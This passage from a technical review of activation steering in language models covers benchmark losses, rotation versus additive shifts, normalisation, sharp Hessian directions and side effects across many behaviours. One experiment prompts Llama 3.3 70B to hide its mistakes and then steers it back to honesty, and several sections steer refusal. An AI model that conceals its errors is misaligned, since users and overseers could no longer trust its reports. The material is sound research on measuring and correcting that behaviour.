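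The grades come from GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench, in which five people each graded 30 steered replies. The language model's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.58, about the same as two people's grades correlated with each other (0.57). The model was therefore about as good a grader as another person, but people agreed only moderately. Averaging over many replies reduces random errors but not any consistent bias in the grading.

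### MMLU scores in six models

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) checked whether CAA vectors damage general ability by measuring six chat models' multiple-choice accuracy, which needs no grader. It used vectors for three behaviours: preferring immediate rewards, opposing LGBTQ rights, and showing awareness of being a language model. The paper applied each vector at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, giving six steered scores per model.

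| Model | MMLU without steering (%) | MMLU with steering (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | −0.1 to +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | −1.6 to −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | −3.2 to +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | −8.5 to −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | −3.2 to +12.3 |

Li, Fastowski and colleagues conclude that steering left performance virtually unchanged, which is fair for the 3B and 32B Qwen models and roughly right for the 14B one. But Llama 2 7B Chat lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six runs.

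The largest change in the table is a 12.3-point gain for Qwen2.5 7B, but the vector probably didn't add any knowledge to the model. Without steering, the model scored 20 points lower than the 3B model from the same family, so something about the test must have held it back, perhaps the required answer format. A vector that fixed the format would raise the score.

Gemma's score changed by less than a tenth of a point across six runs, but this result is even less informative. The model scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test can't show whether steering harmed it.

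The researchers also tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Llama lost up to 3.7 points and Gemma up to 1.1. Each of the four Qwen models kept the same score, to one decimal place, in every run. A vector that changed Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 12 points would probably change a few trivia answers too, so these unchanged scores are weak evidence that steering is harmless.

### A 16-point loss in a 70-billion-parameter model

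*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports the largest MMLU loss from a probe direction. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes, then tried to restore its honesty by steering. They trained a logistic probe on honest and dishonest replies to 50 scenarios and steered along the probe's weights at layer 26 of 80. In this model, the probe weights and the mean difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers, so the results should roughly apply to either direction.

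They compared three ways of using the direction. The first adds the same vector to every token. The other two first compute the token's position along the direction, $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$, and act only if it is below the probe's boundary $m$ between dishonest and honest. The target method moves every such token to the same point $s$, far on the honest side:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} .$$

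The mirror method moves it by a multiple of its distance from the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - \rho)\,\hat{v} .$$

Another language model graded honesty from 0 to 100. With a prompt that asked for honesty and no steering, the grade was 93.

| Method | Honesty under the dishonest prompt | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 |
| Constant vector | 75 | about 69 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 |
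| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 |

The target method did the most damage, which is surprising because it was meant to leave well-behaved tokens alone. The experimenters think the boundary was in the wrong place for ordinary text. They had fitted it to replies about the model's own mistakes, and the activations for many neutral tokens, including those in MMLU questions, also fell below it, so the method changed them even though they needed no correction.

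The two formulas show why this hurt the target method most. The target method gives tokens just below the boundary almost its full push, while the mirror method moves them very little. At the target method's chosen strength, $s$ is 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. Suppose that the boundary is at 0, honest replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a neutral token sits at −0.1. The target method moves this token to 8.2, a shift of 8.3. The mirror method, with $\alpha = 4$, moves it by only 0.8.

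Results from a second model support this explanation. In Qwen3.6 27B, the target method at the same setting changed the MMLU score by at most about 0.6 points. When the experimenters steered Llama towards compassion instead of honesty, the target method lowered the score by 4 points, the constant vector by 7 and the mirror method by almost nothing. A more direct check would be to move the honesty boundary in Llama and repeat the MMLU test.

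The mirror method reduced performance only slightly, but it also raised honesty only to 62, while the other two methods reached 75 and 77. Part of its advantage on MMLU may come from steering the model less strongly.

A user who only read the replies might not have noticed the damage. Under the target method, MMLU accuracy dropped by a fifth, but the coherence grade was still 87, compared with 95 for the honest prompt. Coherence and performance differed even more when the experimenters used a constant vector against toxicity. At a strength of 3, the steered replies scored 90.5 for coherence, but on ordinary instructions a grader preferred the steered model's answer to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time. These last two measurements come from slightly different layers (26 and 29).

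Steering also made replies more repetitive in longer conversations. With a constant vector for compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, an increase that a test with a single question and answer would have missed.

### Does a larger model lose less?

Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in these experiments, had a large loss, so size alone doesn't prevent one. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest was the least affected on MMLU, the 14B model lost up to 3.2 points, and the 32B model lost about 1.5 points in every run.

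In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder rather than a mean difference or a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer finds features that distinguish texts with and without that quality and changes those features' values.

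The models answered 171 MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning under each of 14 such descriptions. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies on scales up to 5.

| Method | 8B: accuracy (%) | 8B: coherence | 8B: behaviour | 70B: accuracy (%) | 70B: coherence | 70B: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 85.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Prompting | 66.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 73.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
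| Both | 52.9 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The larger model lost 12 points of accuracy and the smaller one lost 18, but the requested behaviour mattered more than model size. On the 8B model, accuracy stayed around 61% when Auto Steer made the replies concise, diplomatic or persuasive. It fell to 33% for emotional replies, 32% for humorous ones and 25% for educational ones, which is no better than guessing. Some of this loss may come from replies that didn't mark an answer, which were counted as wrong.

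Sprejer and colleagues argue that the damage comes from how steering changes activations, not from the behaviours themselves, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. The table supports this only in part. Prompting hardly changed the 70B model's behaviour, so its unchanged accuracy isn't surprising. A fair test would compare prompting and steering where they change behaviour equally. On the 8B model, however, combining the two methods gave better accuracy and more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, which suggests that Auto Steer was an inefficient way to get that behaviour.

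All these models have public weights. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't normally give outsiders when they offer a model only over the internet. The loss of performance could therefore be quite different in the strongest current models. Sprejer and colleagues mention one study of a closed model, by Durmus and colleagues, who steered features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The side effects were unpredictable there too, and the model lost coherence at extreme strengths.

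### Methods that fail in new models

Even the intended effect of steering may not carry over from one model to another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that researchers had originally tried on only a few models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They didn't test the mean difference or probe weights, so their results don't directly show how much steering with those vectors harms performance.

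DoLa compares the next-token probabilities computed from an early layer with those from the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability rises in between. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. DoLa adds no vector to the model's activations. The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is a sum of average attention-head outputs and is added to the residual stream, while a task vector replaces the residual stream at one layer.

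Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. It raised the share of probability given to true answers on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama 7B model and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia 6.9B. The share didn't change in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B, and it fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. These results use the settings that gave each model its best result on a related TruthfulQA score. In several models, true and false answers gained probability at the same layer, so comparing layers couldn't distinguish them.

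The results for function and task vectors also varied widely. Many models didn't improve, and some got worse, even after a search over layers and other settings. This variation matters here mainly because most experiments on the mean difference and probe weights test only one or two models, so their results may not hold for others.

### Small losses and small gains

Steering doesn't always noticeably harm performance. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested CAA, ITI and two methods based on principal components, the directions of greatest variation in a set of activations. The tests covered six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and eight behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each method, they chose the steering strength that best produced the intended effect on separate data and kept it fixed. To measure general ability, they averaged accuracy over MMLU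 and three other benchmarks.

CAA often left the Llama models' average accuracy nearly unchanged, while the methods based on principal components caused larger and more consistent losses. The CAA result seems to conflict with the losses of 3.6 to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B Chat, but Ding and colleagues steered other behaviours at other strengths, and an average over four benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them.

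Steering with little performance loss is only useful if the vector produces the intended behavior, and whether it did also depended on the model. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions where the right answer avoids a hallucination or is a refusal.

| Model | Hallucination, no steering (%) | Hallucination, CAA (%) | Refusal, no steering (%) | Refusal, CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
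| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58 | 84 | 66 | 78 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 58 | 58 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 | 56 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemma 7B | 72 | 88 | 32 | 54 |

On the hallucination questions, CAA gained 26 points in the 7B Llama model and none in the 13B one. Every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, so a 4-point difference is two answers.

Steering can improve general performance, as ITI did on MMLU with LLaMA-7B. Yang and colleagues saw gains on some measures at low strengths. To check whether any weak disturbance would produce them, they ran the same vectors with the sign reversed on the 2B model. Some of the MMLU gains disappeared and others became losses. The gains that became losses are better evidence that the direction itself affects the answers, because those that only disappeared could have been chance, given how many methods and strengths they had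 tried.

Reversing the sign also helps to separate two kinds of cost. Suppose that a push of strength $\alpha$ changes accuracy by

$$\Delta(\alpha) \approx a\,\alpha - b\,\alpha^2 ,$$

where $a$ describes how the concept itself helps or hinders the task and $b$ is the damage from pushing at all. If $a$ and $b$ are positive, a gentle push raises accuracy, the reverse push lowers it, and a hard push lowers it in either direction. The average of $\Delta(\alpha)$ and $\Delta(-\alpha)$ leaves only the damage that doesn't depend on the sign, and half their difference leaves only the part that does.

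The scores from Li, Fastowski and colleagues include both signs, so this calculation is possible for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Vector | Change at −1.5 (points) | Change at +1.5 (points) | Same for both signs | Depends on sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | −3.6 | −5.0 | −4.3 | 0.7 |
| Opposing LGBTQ rights | −7.5 | −7.3 | −7.4 | 0.1 |
| Awareness of being a model | −8.5 | −4.1 | −6.3 | 2.2 |

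Steering the model toward or away from immediate rewards lowers its MMLU score by about four points, and the direction hardly matters. In Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, the awareness vector raised the score by 12.3 points in one direction and lowered it by 3.2 in the other.

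## Why large shifts disturb later computation

When steering harms a model about equally in both directions, as it did Llama 2 7B Chat, much of the damage probably comes from the size of the shift. A large shift produces activations that the later layers rarely or never received in training, so training did little to shape how those layers respond.

ITI worked best with very large shifts, of 15 or 20 standard deviations. If activations followed a bell curve, a value at least six standard deviations from the mean would occur only about twice in a billion tokens. A step that goes against the usual correlations between an activation's numbers, like the discriminant's in the earlier two-number example, moves the activation even further from its usual range.

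### Inside the next layers

The shift changes the activation's length, and normalisation then undoes that change at the expense of everything else in the activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe the version that Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 use:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} \odot g ,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the activation and $g$ is a list of learned weights, one for each value. Before the multiplication by $g$, every activation comes out with the same length. The more of that length the steering vector takes up, the less remains for what the stream already contained about the text. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the shares are easy to calculate:

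| Length of shift, relative to activation | Length after shift | Original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 89% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 45% |
| 5 | 5.10 | 20% |

The shift also dilutes later layers' contributions. Each block normalises its input, so its output stays roughly the usual size, but that output is added to a residual stream with a larger norm. If the shift has doubled the norm, the next block's output is about half as large as usual relative to the stream.

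Attention can magnify the change. An attention head scores each token for relevance and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which is exponential. If a shift raises one token's score by 1, it multiplies that token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7. An increase of 5 multiplies it by about 148, and the head may then attend to almost nothing else.

Feed-forward units also respond unevenly. A typical unit outputs almost nothing when its input is negative and passes on a positive input. If a unit's input is −2 because its pattern is absent from the text, a shift that adds 1 to that input leaves the unit off, but a shift that adds 5 turns it on. Units that are already on respond in proportion to the shift. Because different units are on for different tokens, the same steering vector affects each token differently.

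### From one token to the next

Most methods add the vector again at every new token. The attention heads also draw on earlier tokens that steering has already altered. If one of those tokens was an odd word choice, the model has to continue from it. A small risk per token can add up. If each token had an independent 1% chance of derailing the reply, 63% of replies would go wrong within 100 tokens.

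*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models' predictions at each position of a reply, steering along mean differences at a strength of 3. In Qwen2.5 7B, the divergence roughly doubled over the reply. In Mistral 7B, steered at layer 14, it grew 3.8 times over 100 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was about 19, so the two models' probabilities for a typical token differed by a factor of more than 100 million.

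This growth is consistent with errors building up, but it doesn't separate the effect of altered activations from the effect of altered text. One way to separate them would be to have a steered model begin a reply and an unsteered model finish it. If the quality of the reply recovered, the altered activations would be causing most of the harm.

### A formula for the damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the idea of out-of-range activations into a formula. They assume that the activations of inputs a model handles well lie in or near a limited region of the activation space. They also assume that the later layers read an activation less reliably the further it is from this region. They describe this reliability with a "validity" factor between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ as the steering strength, it is

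$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p} .$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the region, $L$ sets how far it can move before validity drops noticeably, and $p$ sets how steep the drop is. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three parameters, since steering may reduce validity more in one direction than in the other.

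To connect the formula to data, Xu and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. "Preference" is $\ln(P_+/P_-)$, and "utility" is the log-odds of the two answers together:

$$\text{utility} = \ln \frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-} .$$

They then fitted two curves:

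$$\text{preference} = (k\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = c'\,D(\alpha) + b' .$$

In the first curve, a stronger push moves the activation further towards the concept but also makes the later layers read it less reliably. The second curve reflects only the loss of reliability, because the researchers assume that the steering vector is roughly perpendicular to whatever represents competence at the task.

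The consequences are easiest to see with numbers. Take $\alpha_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$ and $k = 1$, with $c$ and $b$ at zero:

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The intended effect at first grows almost in proportion to the steering strength, peaks at a strength of 2, and then shrinks. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in AxBench, where concepts began to fade from the replies beyond a certain strength. With $p = 0.5$, preference would level off instead of falling.

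The curves fit the measurements closely. Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets, covering psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. For the mean difference, the curves accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in preference and 97% to 99% in utility. Across all methods, including LoRA and changes to the weights of one layer, the worst fit accounted for 83% of the variation.

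However, the researchers measured only the probabilities of the answers. They didn't map the region or measure how far any activation was from it. Instead, they inferred validity from the same curves that validity was meant to explain. Across positive and negative strengths, the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and the preference curve has nine, enough to fit many smooth curves that rise and fall. The fits are good evidence that damage follows a regular pattern as strength increases, but only weak evidence that distance from a region causes the damage.

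Utility is also a narrow measure of competence. A steered model that gave a good answer in different words would have lower utility, because it would assign less probability to the two reference answers.

### Random directions do less harm

Li and colleagues' results on LLaMA-7B suggest that the damage depends on the direction of a shift as well as its distance. At 20 standard deviations, random shifts caused less than a tenth of the KL divergence that mean-difference shifts did.

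Activations probably vary less along a random direction, so 20 standard deviations may have been a smaller shift. But Luo and colleagues found that the difference remains when the shifts have the same length. Vu and Nguyen, who rotate activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found that using a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. They measured the intended behaviour rather than general damage, but their result is consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding.

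Adding a random vector may do less damage than adding an equally long vector computed from differences between texts because the later layers respond strongly to only a few of the thousands of directions in activation space. A random vector usually has only a small component along those few, and a vector computed from texts is more likely to have a sizeable one. Predicting the damage from a shift therefore requires knowing how the later layers respond to its direction as well as how unusual the resulting activation is.

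### Sharp and flat directions

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* measures this response. For each behaviour, the researchers chose a token that signals it at the start of a reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. Their loss $\mathcal{L}(v)$ is the average of $-\ln p$ for that token when the model runs with steering vector $v$. The steering Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives:

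$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i\,\partial v_j} .$$

If we change the steering vector by a small distance $t$ along a direction $u$ of length 1, the loss changes by about its slope along $u$ times $t$, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\,u^\top H u$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and $u^\top H u$ is the curvature along $u$. "Sharp" directions are the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest curvature in absolute value, and "flat" directions are those with the smallest. Computing all of $H$ would take too much computation, so the researchers estimated its sharpest and flattest directions from 12 prompts, which took about 40 seconds per layer. The sharpest direction they found had between 50 and 3,727 times the curvature of the flattest.

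The Hessian has two parts, and the one that usually dominates is

$$\alpha^2 J^\top\!\left(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) J ,$$

averaged over prompts. Here $J$ records how each token's score responds to each number in the activation, and $p$ is the list of next-token probabilities. The chosen token appears nowhere in this expression. The same matrix also determines the KL divergence caused by a small shift:

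$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, v^\top J^\top\!\left(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) J\, v .$$

Sharp directions are therefore mostly those in which a small push changes the model's predictions a lot, whatever behaviour one has in mind.

The researchers tested four behaviours at three layers in each of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, they steered with a rescaled version of the part of the mean difference that lay along the 15 sharpest directions. The model gave the token for the opposite behaviour a higher probability than the token for the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. The researchers conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in every condition.

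That conclusion is too strong for most of the conditions, because random vectors also produced rates of 60% to 86% in them. The measure compares the two tokens only under steering, so it can count an input as a reversal even when the unsteered model already ranked the wrong token higher. The clearest cases are refusal and sycophancy in Llama, where the rates were 99% or 100% at every layer.

Removing the sharp part of the vector gave more useful results. If $e_1, \dots, e_{15}$ are the sharpest directions, the cleaned vector is

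$$v_{\text{cleaned}} = v - \sum_{i=1}^{15} (e_i \cdot v)\,e_i .$$

The sharp part made up about 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, compared with the 0.4% expected for a random vector. Removing it left at least 97% of the vector's length, and the cosine with the original stayed above 0.974. Yet in Llama, this small change cut the KL divergence during generation to between a quarter and a third of its previous value.

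The cleaned vector also did better in open-ended replies in all 25 conditions tested. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, it raised Mistral's score at layer 13 from 0.67 to 0.97. The change was larger for vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests. Qwen refused 78% of these requests without steering. The mean difference lowered this to 36–44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%. Some other gains were small, such as those in a repeat of the sycophancy test with 200 replies per condition, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

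Cleaning the vector also reduced the side effect of refusing harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. At a strength of 2, Qwen fully refused 53% of these requests with the original vector and 6% with the cleaned one.

The original mean differences in this experiment were poor. The researchers computed each from only 20 pairs of texts, and in some models the vectors for three of the four behaviours pointed the wrong way. A vector from hundreds of pairs might gain less from cleaning. But the wrong sign doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the cleaned vector also beat the sign-reversed original in all four refusal conditions and eight of the ten sycophancy conditions where the original had backfired.

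These results make it less clear that damage depends on distance from the usual activations. The cleaned vector moves an activation almost as far as the original does but disturbs the predictions much less. In the condition tested, the sharp directions were also no closer to the directions of greatest variance than random directions would be. Activations might still vary unusually little along the sharp directions. If so, cleaning would make the shift much smaller in standard deviations. Measuring the variance along these directions would show whether this is the case.

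### Rotating instead of adding

If a change in length causes the damage, the obvious fix is to rotate the activation towards the steering direction while keeping its length fixed. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) proposes such a rotation, out of concern that the change in length from adding a steering vector degrades open-ended text.

Vu and Nguyen's method rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, $b_1$, is a mean difference. The other, $b_2$, captures how the mean difference varies from layer to layer. If $h_P$ is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, steering to an angle $\theta$ gives

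$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2) .$$

The rotation changes only the part of the activation inside the plane, without changing that part's length. Vu and Nguyen apply it just after each normalisation step, so the attention and feed-forward blocks receive inputs of the usual length. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along $b_1$.

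The adaptive version was tested on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 10-degree intervals around the circle. Accuracy on six benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered model's, and in many cases exceeded it. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the standard error of a score is up to five percentage points, and the test could easily miss a small loss.

Qwen2.5 3B was the exception, losing accuracy on all the benchmarks at angles between about 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen suspect that another feature overlaps with the plane, though some of the loss in mathematics came from correct answers in the wrong format. Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, while the models from 7B to 14B stayed coherent.

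Dang and Ngo (2026) report a more complete collapse in *Selective Steering*. When they used the non-adaptive rotation at every layer, accuracy on a 100-question version of MMLU fell from 61% to zero in Qwen2.5 3B and from 71% to zero in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute this to Vu and Nguyen's formula changing the activation's length, but the formula preserves length, so preserving length evidently doesn't prevent a collapse. Both models kept their scores when Dang and Ngo rotated only at layers where the two classes' averages lay on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. That version also rotated every activation by the same angle instead of to the same angle, so the choice of layers may not be the only reason it worked.

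### What the length is for

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the reasoning behind rotation on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes trained on ordinary activations and on activations rescaled to length 1 were almost equally accurate, while probes trained on the length alone did little better than guessing. So the information about these concepts lies in the activation's direction, as advocates of rotation assume.

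But keeping the length of activations fixed didn't prevent the harm. Aparin and Gaintseva gave every activation a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the mean difference in two ways. They either rotated the activation, which kept its length, or added as much of the mean difference as each token needed, which made it longer. Both methods produce the same direction. At high values of $\gamma$, rotation raised perplexity on ordinary text much more than addition did and lowered MMLU accuracy more.

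At $\gamma = 0.7$, stretching the rotated activations to 1.2 times their length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the intended behaviour stayed within about 2.5 points across the lengths tested. This was the greatest length tested, so longer activations might have worked better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. The geometry makes this more concrete. With $\gamma = 0.7$, rotation shrinks the part of the activation at right angles to the steering vector to $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2}$, or 71%, of its original size. Addition leaves that part unchanged and, if the activation started at right angles to the vector, makes the whole about 40% longer. Normalisation removes this difference in length from the next block's input, but the difference remains in the residual stream. Later layers add outputs of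 about the same size either way, so after rotation those outputs are larger relative to what the stream already contained. Stretching the rotated activation by a factor of 1.2 brings the part at right angles back to 86% of its original size.

Other comparisons make the role of length less clear. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token's activation, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference. Turning every activation by the same angle also preserves length, but it caused much higher perplexity than adding a constant vector and restoring the length. Unlike a fixed angle, a constant vector turns long activations less than short ones. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at three quarters of the way through each model, later than the layers that usually work best.

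Rotation does sometimes work better than an additive shift. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) presents a method for making models safer, in which rotation defended against harmful prompts more successfully than a matched additive shift. Both left the activations of harmless prompts mostly in place, so they differed mainly on the prompts they were meant to change. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how much either one harms general performance.

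Another way to avoid unusual activations is to steer towards ones the model could plausibly produce itself. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for logic puzzles. They trained small networks to predict, from a model's activation on a puzzle about flowers and water, its activation on the same puzzle with letters in place of the nouns. They then blended the two:

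$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat{h} ,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the predicted activation and $\alpha$ rises towards its maximum over the course of the puzzle. At the maximum strengths that worked best, about 0.4 to 0.6, perplexity on ordinary web text rose by at most 5%. At 0.8 and above, it rose by more than 10%. The networks had learned only from puzzles, so their predictions for web text may have been poor. But even a perfectly ordinary activation can be the wrong one for a particular token, and at a strength of 0.8 only a fifth of the token's own activation is left.

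## Why one direction changes several behaviours at once

Even a steering shift small enough to leave the text fluent may change a reply's length or tone along with the intended behaviour, because a steering vector usually represents more than one concept. This is partly because the model's representations of different concepts overlap, and partly because the texts used to compute the vector often differ in more than one way.

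### Overlapping directions

Under superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some feature directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a small network had to store five features in two dimensions, and training arranged them like the corners of a regular pentagon. Researchers call this overlap interference, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines as a non-zero dot product between two feature directions. In the pentagon, each feature has a dot product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two.

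The arrangement works because the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. If one feature is present at a strength of 1, its neighbours get a false reading of 0.31. A threshold of 0.31 filters this out. But if both neighbours of a feature are present, the false readings add up to 0.62 and exceed the threshold.

Steering interferes with this filtering in two ways. A push of 2 along one feature also gives its neighbours a reading of 0.62. Even a push of normal strength makes the feature present at every steered token, so it occurs alongside other features far more often than it did in training.

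How much steering along one behaviour's direction changes another behaviour depends on the angle between their directions. Suppose that later layers compute caution as the dot product of the activation with $d = (1, 0)$, and formality as its dot product with $f = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Adding $2d$ to the activation raises caution by 2 and formality by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

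To change caution alone, we can push along $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $f$. Each unit of this push raises caution by only 0.8, so the push has to be 2.5 long instead of 2. If the cosine between the caution direction and $f$ were 0.9, the push would have to be 2.3 times as long as the original, which brings back the problems of large shifts. This method also fails once the other features' directions span the whole space, because no push is then at right angles to all of them.

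In a real model, most overlaps are probably much smaller. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. But the directions for related concepts needn't be random. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also describes how interference in toy models grows as more features share a space.

### Training pairs that differ in more than one way

A vector can also contain a second concept if that concept is correlated with the intended one in the training texts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on these texts to recognise French could also learn to use the gender of the people in them.

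As the experiment with lopsided topics showed, the mean difference picks up such imbalances too. Suppose that 80% of the French texts and 50% of the English ones are about men, and the rest are about women. If language and gender make separate contributions to the activation, then

$$\Delta\mu = \text{French} - \text{English} + 0.3 \times (\text{men} - \text{women}) .$$

Steering towards French with this vector also steers towards men, even if the model's directions for the two concepts are at right angles. Balancing the texts would remove the second term, but not the spill-over in the caution example, where the vector contained only one concept and the overlap was in how later layers processed it.

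Some differences are hard to balance because they come with the behaviour. Thorough explanations tend to be longer, so a vector for thoroughness may also be a vector for length.

### The effects of steering on 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others. The behaviours range from empathy and humour to explaining code and refusing risky requests. They computed a mean difference for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and used these differences to steer Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

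For each vector, they found the range of steering strengths at which the text stayed readable, then generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths within it. The upper limit of this range was at most 6% of the average activation's length in Gemma 3 4B, and between 30% and 80% in Qwen2.5 7B. Another language model graded every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They put the slope of each grade against steering strength in a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. In each model, about 50 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and the results below are for those vectors.

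Steering each behaviour had about 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects, or 33% to 50% of those possible. The median significant effect changed the grade by 0.20 to 0.25 between the lowest and highest steering strengths, but some effects were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the grade for initiative by 1.09, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the grade for giving examples by 0.92. In a small test, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed grades by only about 0.007.

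A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching were at one end of this pattern, and short, punchy answers were at the other. In text from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation in grades, so these behaviours don't normally vary together this much.

The training prompts may have given many of the vectors a shared tendency to elaborate, which would explain this pattern. The pattern could also arise without any fault in the vectors, because a model that writes more has more room for examples and suggestions. But length alone explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and about half of the significant effects were largely unrelated to the shared pattern.

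The grades are less certain than one would expect from the number of replies. A second language model agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers graded 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, their grades correlated with the model's at 0.70 or higher for only four behaviours.

### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

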